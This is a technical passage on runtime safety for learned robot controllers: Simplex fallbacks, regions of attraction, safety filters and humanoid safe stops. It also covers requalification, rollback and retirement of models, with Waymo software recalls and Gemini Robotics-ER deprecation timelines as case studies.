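The high-performance controller, here the learned policy, drives the robot most of the time and needs no safety guarantee. The high-assurance controller is slower or less capable, but simple enough that engineers can work out where it is reliable. A decision module checks the robot's state many times a second and selects which controller runs the motors.

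The decision module switches to the fallback when the robot gets close to a state that the fallback couldn't handle, so it doesn't need to identify the cause, such as a knocked camera or a bad retraining run. A monitor that detects unfamiliar images or hesitant actions can trigger the same switch earlier.

### The region of attraction

A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it will always bring the robot to a target state, such as standing still or driving along a planned path. Engineers also have to exclude any state from which the robot would reach the target but hit something on the way.

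Braking is the simplest example. Suppose a robot drives at speed $v$ towards an obstacle at distance $d$. If the brakes act after a reaction time $t_r$ and then slow the robot at a rate $a$, it can stop in time only if

$$d \ge v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and maximum braking of 1.0 m/s², the robot needs 0.30 + 1.125 ≈ 1.43 m to stop. If the policy is still driving at that speed when the obstacle is 1.3 m away, the robot will hit it even if the fallback brakes as hard as it can.

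The switch therefore has to happen before the robot leaves the region. If the decision module runs every 0.05 s, the policy drives the robot another 7.5 cm before the next check, so the module has to test the robot's predicted state at that check as well as its current state.

When a robot's state has more than two parts, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy. It is zero at the target state and falls steadily while the fallback is in control. A common choice is

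$$V(x) = x^{\top} P x$$

where $x$ lists the deviations from the target, such as a tilt and its rate of change, and the matrix $P$ weights them. If $V$ falls everywhere inside the boundary $V(x) = c$, the fallback never carries the robot across that boundary, so it can recover the robot from any state inside.

Nesti and colleagues used this method for a pole that a motorised arm balances upright, and scaled $V$ to put the boundary at 1. When a strong push sent the pole towards the boundary, the fallback took over and brought it back. Their decision module tests only the current state, because their estimated region is much smaller than the true one. This never caused a fall in their experiments, but they advise other designers to use a prediction.

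Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, estimated the region by simulation. Their wheeled delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. The fallback was pure pursuit, a conventional method that steers towards a point further along the path. They simulated it from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, and set the edge of the region using the states from which it failed to settle. Inside that edge, the robot strayed at most 0.681 m from the path. Because it could move 0.05 m between checks, they lowered that limit to 0.631 m.

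If the estimated region is too large, the robot can reach states from which it can't recover, and if it is too small, the fallback keeps interrupting the policy unnecessarily.

### Tests on mobile robots

Jäger and colleagues paired this fallback with a learned controller whose training they had deliberately cut short. On a simulated track with square corners, the controller strayed up to 2.75 m from the path on its own and up to 0.94 m with the fallback. A fully trained controller also exceeded the 1 m limit on its own, with a deviation of 1.38 m, which the fallback reduced to 0.71 m. The fallback also reduced the average speed from 0.73 to 0.49 m/s.

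The 0.94 m was within the limit but well above the 0.681 m they had calculated, because the random paths had no corners that sharp. They also tested the system on a real robot, but published only a video, with no measurements.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) report measurements from a physical robot with two versions of a path-following fallback, a slower one with a larger region of attraction and a faster one with a smaller region. They calculated the regions in advance for different path curvatures, so that on a gentle bend the robot doesn't have to obey the limits for a sharp one.

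In an idealised simulation, they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. Predicting one step (0.05 s) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 m of its path in all 4,000 runs, but it was not enough on the real robot. The table combines their results for three circular paths and three fallback set-ups, with faults injected at random moments.

| Prediction | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
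|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The model used to calculate the regions left out wheel slip, motor delay and limits on acceleration. Predicting further ahead makes up for this by triggering the switch earlier, but Jäger and colleagues found a suitable prediction length by experiment, so the mathematical guarantee does not fully cover the real robot. There were no violations in 70 interventions, but the true violation rate could still be as high as about 4 percent.

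In separate runs without injected faults, a policy trained by behaviour cloning drove the robot along an urban test track, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 s. Excluding the start and end of each run, the fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. This is weak evidence that the fallback prevented an accident, because there were only three runs and none in which the policy drove alone for comparison.

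### Switching back

If the fallback returns control as soon as the robot is back inside the boundary, the policy may push it out again a moment later. Switching rapidly between the two controllers can make a robot unstable even if each is stable on its own.

Engineers can prevent this with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. On the balancing pole, the fallback takes over when $V$ reaches 1 and returns control only when $V$ falls below 0.1. Engineers can also set a minimum time under the fallback, called the dwell time. In their 2025 design, Jäger and colleagues set it to the longest recovery in their simulations, 12.45 s, so even a brief error kept the robot at low speed for a long time. In 2026 Jäger and colleagues replaced the fixed wait with a smaller inner region. Their analysis shows that switching can't destabilise the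 robot once it is inside this region, so the policy can resume immediately. With the 0.75 s prediction, interventions on the wider circles then lasted a few seconds on average.

Neither method helps if the policy is permanently impaired. If the camera has been knocked out of position, for example, the policy may drive the robot back to the boundary after every recovery, so the system also needs a limit on retries. *Stand Up, NAO!* (2025) describes such a limit for a small humanoid. The robot stops trying to stand up if it fails several times in a row or its software detects a broken joint or faulty motor, because further attempts could cause more damage. On a small wheeled rover that Nesti and colleagues also tested, a person has to acknowledge each safety stop before the learned controller can drive again.

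### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the policy in control and alters only the commands that would be unsafe. Many filters use a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter looks for the command $u$ closest to the policy's command $u_\pi$ that doesn't use up the remaining margin too quickly:

$$\min_u \|u - u_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

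Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall, so $h = d - 0.5$. With α = 1 per second and the wall 1.5 m away, the robot may approach at no more than 1.0 m/s. The filter cuts a command of 1.5 m/s to 1.0 m/s and leaves a command of 0.8 m/s unchanged.

The robot can therefore keep working in situations where a Simplex system would replace the policy. But Jäger and colleagues point out several drawbacks. If the robot's dynamics are complicated, the optimisation may take too long. It may also find no acceptable command, for example because two constraints conflict or the motors can't brake hard enough. Near the limit, small fluctuations can turn the correction on and off many times a second, which makes the motion jerky and wears the motors. Finding a valid $h$ for a complicated robot is also difficult.

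Blending avoids sudden changes by mixing the two controllers' commands:

$$u = (1-\sigma)\,u_\pi + \sigma\,u_{\text{fallback}}$$

The weight σ rises from 0 to 1 as the robot approaches a limit. But the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the policy steers left around a pillar and the fallback steers right, the average can send the robot straight into the pillar.

The rover's safety software reads distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR). It caps the speed at 1.5 m/s when an obstacle is fairly near and at 1.0 m/s when it is nearer, and stops the rover when the obstacle is closer still. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the software triggered a stop within 100 ms.

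A robot can stay within all its safety limits and still fail at its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested this in simulation by injecting faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. The vehicle completed about 44 percent of its missions both without protection and with a Simplex fallback that checked only driving safety. A monitor that also predicted whether the vehicle could still complete the mission raised this to 73 percent. Likewise, a fallback designed only to prevent injury would not take over from an arm that keeps missing the parts it reaches for.

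### Fallbacks for different robots

The right response depends on what the robot's body does when it stops, and on whether anything else can finish the task.

| Robot or situation | Fallback | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Protective stop, an automatic stop that a safety function triggers | The gripper drops its load |
| Wheeled base | Braking | The wheels slide, or a tall load tips the robot over |
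| Quadruped or humanoid | Standing still, sitting down or a controlled fall | The robot is in mid-stride or a leg motor has failed |
| Task that engineers can program | Slower conventional controller | The controller relies on the same faulty sensor |
| Robot that can wait safely | Remote operator | The connection is slow or fails |

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it comes to a controlled stop and then loses power. In category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power. According to *Physical AI*, an emergency stop generally has to be category 0 or 1. The standard allows an exception if keeping the power on prevents another hazard and the machine keeps checking that it is still.

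Cutting the power works well for many fixed arms and wheeled vehicles because they come to rest without it. Cutting it can be dangerous if the motors or gripper are holding something up. An electromagnet drops a steel part when it loses power, and an arm without brakes sinks under its own weight.

A humanoid needs powered motors even to stand still. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap" and reports that balancing humanoids do not yet have a certified alternative to cutting the power. Freezing the joints is not a safe substitute, because a legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall.

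A humanoid's emergency stop therefore has to start another controller. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes one that brings the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. A neural network trained on simulations predicts which states the controller can do this from. The set of these states, which the paper calls the "safe-stoppable envelope", plays the same role as a region of attraction.

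During a fast run or a sharp turn, the robot may be outside that envelope. Forcing it to stop upright can then be worse than a controlled fall, according to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026). The paper's system estimates whether the robot can still stop on its feet and chooses between a stop controller and a fall controller. On a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, the stop controller succeeded from 96.4 percent of 179,650 starting states and failed from about 6,500. The stop controller is itself a learned policy, so it is harder to analyse than a simple high-assurance controller. The simulated result also doesn't show how a real G1 with a worn knee would stop. Before putting any legged robot to work, an operator should ask the manufacturer what its stop button does and test the button with the robot in a harness.

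A slower conventional controller can keep production going. If the learned policy for a picking arm fails, a scripted routine could pick parts from a tray with fixed positions. A VLA that follows written instructions seldom has an equivalent, because engineers use VLAs for tasks they can't easily program. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for systems that use such models, but their proposal is a research agenda, not a tested design. For now, the fallback for a VLA will often be only to stop or withdraw the arm.

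A remote operator can handle situations that no program covers, but needs time to understand them. If that takes 3 seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s meanwhile travels 4.5 m, so it must first reach a state it can hold without help. A robot that is safe may still be unable to finish its task, for example because it has dropped a part or fallen over. Restarting the software does not fix these problems, so the operator has to inspect the scene before restarting.

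### Requalifying the fallback

Suppose the robot that needs 1.43 m to stop weighs 70 kg, and its motors can brake with a force of 70 N. Adding a 30 kg load reduces its braking from 1.0 to 0.7 m/s². The stopping distance from 1.5 m/s becomes

$$1.5 \times 0.2 + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 0.7} \approx 1.91 \text{ m}$$

If the decision module still starts to brake at 1.6 m, which used to leave 17 cm to spare, the robot now hits the obstacle at about 0.66 m/s.

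The policy may handle the heavier load well, so trials that count completed deliveries might not reveal that the robot needs a longer distance to stop. An engineer has to measure the stopping distance with the new load. The decision module can then brake earlier, or the operator can limit the speed to about 1.28 m/s, at which the loaded robot still stops within 1.43 m.

A longer reaction time has a similar effect. If a new sensor or slower monitor adds 0.2 s, the robot travels another 0.3 m before it brakes. Stopping distance also depends on the floor. Nesti and colleagues set the rover's speed zones by experiment because its wheels slid on the corridor floor. They checked the zones by driving the rover at a wall at nearly 3 m/s. Anyone who moves the rover to a different floor should repeat that test.

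Even a new policy can invalidate the fallback. Nesti and colleagues made the rover's safety zones smaller at the sides than at the front because larger side zones would have caused needless stops in a 2 m wide corridor. They considered this safe because the learned controller never drove faster than 1 m/s. When they doubled its output to imitate a cyberattack, the rover weaved more and came close enough to the walls to trigger the speed limits. It still finished the course without a safety stop, but they report only one such run.

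A calculated region of attraction is valid only for the hardware values the analysis covered. For the balancing pole, Nesti and colleagues varied the model's parameters by 5 percent and found no unrecoverable state inside the estimated region. A pole 20 percent heavier would need a new check. Repeating the calculation may not take long, since Jäger and colleagues needed about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of their fallback. An operator would also have to repeat the driving tests that set the prediction length.

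The fallback should pass its own tests before anyone runs trials of the policy on the changed robot, because it has to prevent damage during those trials.

### Faults that affect both controllers

A fallback can't correct a fault it shares with the policy. Suppose the policy, the fallback and the decision module all use the same position estimate, which places the robot 0.8 m too far to the left. The robot will drive 0.8 m to the right of its path while the decision module calculates a deviation of zero. Switching controllers wouldn't help, because the fallback would follow the same wrong line.

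On the rover, the fallback and the decision module do not use the camera. They also run in a separate virtual machine, so a crash in the learned controller's software should not stop them. But the learned controller and the fallback use the same LiDAR, and a fault in it could give both wrong data.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply the idea of independent perception to automated driving. Their safety layer finds obstacles in LiDAR data with a geometric method that involves no machine learning. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

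$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the method's settings. The method can detect a low obstacle only at close range, so this condition sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes.

An earlier version, Perception Simplex, often braked for obstacles in the next lane because it had no information about lanes. Synergistic Simplex takes lane positions from the learned system. Bansal and colleagues allow this only for outputs that are independent of the learned obstacle detector, because a fault in an output the detector relies on could disable both the detector and its backup.

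The systems were tested in simulation, with ten runs per condition, and the learned system was made to miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned system alone crashed in every run, while both Simplex versions always stopped. When it was in the next lane, Perception Simplex completed the route in one of ten runs and Synergistic Simplex in seven. In a separate test, the safety layer passed information about the missed obstacle to the route planner so it could plan a way round, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

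In this set-up, the lane positions may not be independent of the obstacle detections, because one neural network produces both from the same camera and LiDAR data. A fault in the network's shared layers could affect both. The safety proof also assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles don't move towards the car.

A robot that works among people can't rely on the last assumption. With its original brakes, the robot in the stopping example takes 1.7 s to stop from 1.5 m/s. A person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers about 2.4 m in that time, so the robot has to start braking when the person is about 3.8 m away rather than 1.43 m.

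## When is a controller or model rolled back or retired?

An operator suspends a controller by temporarily taking it out of use, or by limiting where and how fast the robot may work with it. A rollback returns the robot to an earlier version of the controller. Retirement withdraws a version permanently, though sometimes from only one kind of hardware. For example, a company might retire a version from arms with a new gripper but keep using it on its other arms.

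Operators usually suspend a controller first because suspension takes effect at once and doesn't require another working version. The next step depends on the reason for the suspension. If a changed robot fails requalification and a repair doesn't help, the operator needs a retrained policy or an earlier one that suits the hardware. After an incident, a rollback helps only if the current version introduced the fault. The operator can retire a model that no longer fits any robot in the fleet. When a supplier ends support, a model on the supplier's servers stops working, while a local copy keeps running but receives no more fixes.

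### Why the earlier version may not fit the robot

Restoring a robot's old policy may not undo a bad update if the hardware has changed since that policy last ran. If a technician replaced the wrist camera and developers retrained the policy to suit it, the old policy may now reach for the wrong place. On a web server, engineers can often undo a bad update within minutes by sending requests back to the old version, which ran on the same kind of machine the day before.

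A policy depends on the motor firmware, the monitor's alarm thresholds and the code that prepares its images, so engineers who roll it back have to restore matching versions of all three. A rollback also brings back every fault the update fixed. The robot has to be in a safe state before anyone swaps its policy, which is harder to achieve with a humanoid holding a box than with a server.

Suppose a company has 40 picking arms in three hardware versions. The table shows which models have passed their tests on each.

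| Model | A: original camera and gripper (12 arms) | B: new wrist camera (20 arms) | C: new camera and longer gripper (8 arms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qualified | Failed | Not tested |
| 2 | Qualified, in use | Qualified | Failed |
| 3 | Not tested | Qualified, in use | Qualified, in use |

If model 3 starts crushing parts, the 20 B arms can go back to model 2. The 8 C arms have no earlier model that passed, so the company has to suspend them or run a scripted routine. The 12 A arms carry on as before. But if engineers trace the fault to bad demonstrations used to train both model 2 and model 3, only the A arms still have a usable model, and the other 28 must stop.

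At 445 trials per pair and two minutes per trial, testing all nine pairs would take about 134 hours. Qualifying only two models for each hardware version would take less time. It requires six passes, and the company already has five. Model 2 has failed on the C arms, so the sixth pass may require more training as well as more testing.

Nobody runs model 1 any more, but it is the only rollback option for the A arms. The company should keep the model's files and test results until those arms have new cameras. The robots' software should also block a model from loading on hardware where it hasn't passed testing, because staff in a hurry to restart production may not check the table.

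A model's earlier qualification can also go out of date. Model 1 may have qualified when the gearboxes were new, so after rolling back to it, the operator should replay a recorded movement and run some supervised trials. A rollback is also a change to the machine, so it may carry the same legal duties as other modifications.

### Waymo's software recalls

Recalls of Waymo's driverless taxis provide a public record of how the company withdrew or restricted faulty software. Manufacturers report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. Waymo owns its taxis and updates their software itself, so it can carry out a recall without returning cars to a dealer.

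NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 Waymo vehicles. Some had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then driven on before the lights went off. The software already had a feature meant to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, which sometimes made it wrongly calculate that the waiting car was in the way.

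Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September and identified the cause in October. It installed a correction across the whole fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Its report describes neither a rollback nor an interim restriction. Returning to the software release used before 20 August might have removed the fault sooner, but could also have brought back other problems.

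The report's only evidence for the fix is that Waymo installed it after "successful validation". According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began investigating on 6 November 2026 whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025. That suggests the fix did not eliminate the problem, but it doesn't show that the fix had no effect, because the period after the fix was about six times as long as the period from the first case to the end of the update. Even if the fix had halved the incident rate, about three-quarters of the incidents would have come after it.

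Waymo responded to two later faults by restricting where its cars could drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with two generations of the driving system. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA told the company to amend the report to describe that remedy.

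The other fault involved freeway construction zones. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. All vehicles capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June.

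Both reports list affected systems dating back to March 2022, so there was probably no recent version without these faults. Restricting the cars was a better immediate response than a rollback.

Waymo's construction-zone report, filed on 2 July, describes what the new software does, including slowing down when it detects a possible construction zone, but gives no test results. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The department cited three cars that had entered construction zones and a fourth that had tried to pass a police car slowing traffic. Waymo then filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that this recall followed 11 entries into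 such lanes and that the cars were staying off freeways until Waymo had a final fix. The June update apparently hadn't fixed every cause of the problem.

One lesson for a robot operator is to test a correction in the situation that caused the incident, and to count how often that situation arises. Ten failures in a month is a failure rate of 10% if the robot met the situation 100 times, but only 0.1% if it met it 10,000 times.

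### Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models

Waymo decides when to replace its own software, but a company that uses a hosted model depends on its supplier's decision and can get little notice, as happened with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER ("embodied reasoning") models. These models accept text, images, video and audio. They return text, such as a list of steps or the position of an object in an image, and do not drive motors directly. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a system in which the ER model plans the task and tracks progress, while a separate vision-language-action (VLA) model produces the movements.

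In Google's *Gemini deprecations*, "deprecation" means the announcement that support for a model is ending and that the model will later be shut down and become unavailable. The table uses the dates in Google's release notes.

| Version | Released | Shutdown announced | Shutdown date | Notice | Release to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER 1.5 | 25 September 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 16 days | 217 days |
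| ER 1.6 | 14 April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 32 days | 139 days |
| ER 2 | 30 July 2026 | None by 13 October 2026 | None | – | – |

The release notes confirm that Google shut down version 1.5 on 30 April. The notes up to 13 October list no shutdown of version 1.6, so 31 August is only its announced shutdown date.

All three versions were previews, so customers could expect less stability than from a finished product. Google gave 103 days' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model that had left preview. Published dates can also change. In June 2026, Google listed 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in September it promised to keep the 2.5 models running until further notice.

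Sixteen days is enough for one round of testing but leaves little time to fix problems. The 445-trial comparison described earlier would take about four working days. If the new model failed, the customer would have less than two weeks to find the cause, rewrite the model's instructions and test again. After the shutdown, the customer could not roll back to the old model or run it for comparison.

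Customers may only need to replace the model's name in their code, as Google's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* explains to users of version 1.5. But the new name refers to a different model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* gives Gemini 3.0 Flash as the basis of version 1.6, while Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) gives Gemini 3.5 Flash as the basis of version 2. The input limit also fell after version 1.5, for which Google's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* lists a maximum of 1,048,576 tokens, the units into which a model divides its input. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists an eighth of that, 131,072, for both later versions. A robot that sent long videos to version 1.5 might have to shorten them.

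A customer who changes the model's name should therefore test at least these functions again:

- finding the right objects in images from the robot's own cameras
- putting the steps of a task in a safe and workable order
- recognising when a step has succeeded or failed
- calling the robot's software functions with the right values
- replying in time, including when the network is slow

The customer also needs to repeat trials of the whole system. The new model may generate differently worded instructions for the VLA, and some VLAs succeed much less often when the wording changes. Joint calibration and measured stopping distances remain valid because the ER model doesn't affect them.

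If nobody changes the model name in the robot's requests, requests to the old model should fail after the shutdown, and the robot needs a local fallback. The problem is harder to notice when the supplier redirects requests to another model. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a general-purpose model released eight weeks earlier, now went automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A robot that used such a model for planning could keep working with a model nobody had tested on it.

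Google DeepMind also tells customers not to use ER 2 for safety-critical work. Parada reports that the model can detect people nearby and trigger a safe stop, but an operator should treat this as an addition to the robot's separate safety functions.

### A frozen local model or a hosted one

An operator who runs a local model with fixed weights can choose when to change it. The test results stay valid as long as the robot remains in its qualified configuration, and a network failure doesn't stop the robot. But known faults and security holes remain, and the robot wears even though the model doesn't change. After a few years, the supplier may no longer be able to retrain the model for a new gripper, or the computer it runs on may be out of production.

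An operator who freezes a model also misses improvements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer and is available only to selected testers. Google DeepMind adapted this model and its predecessor to robots that were new to both. With the most adaptation data, the new model succeeded 53.3 percent of the time on the SO-101 arm, compared with 6.7 percent for the old one. On a robot from Dexmate, the figures were 75.6 and 33.3 percent. These are the developer's own results, but they suggest that keeping an old model when the hardware changes can mean a lower success rate than upgrading.

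The supplier of a hosted model can correct or introduce a fault for every customer at once. One software update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, and another corrected it. Frequent updates are therefore useful only if somebody tests them on the hardware that will run them.

For a policy that drives motors, a local model with scheduled updates is usually the better choice, because the operator can test each update on every hardware version, release it in stages and keep the previous version ready. A hosted model suits planning better, if the robot can wait safely for a reply and other software checks each plan before the robot acts on it. The contract should bar the provider from redirecting requests to another model without notice, and should give enough notice for two full rounds of testing with a repair in between. For a fleet with several hardware versions, this work could easily take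 more than 32 days.
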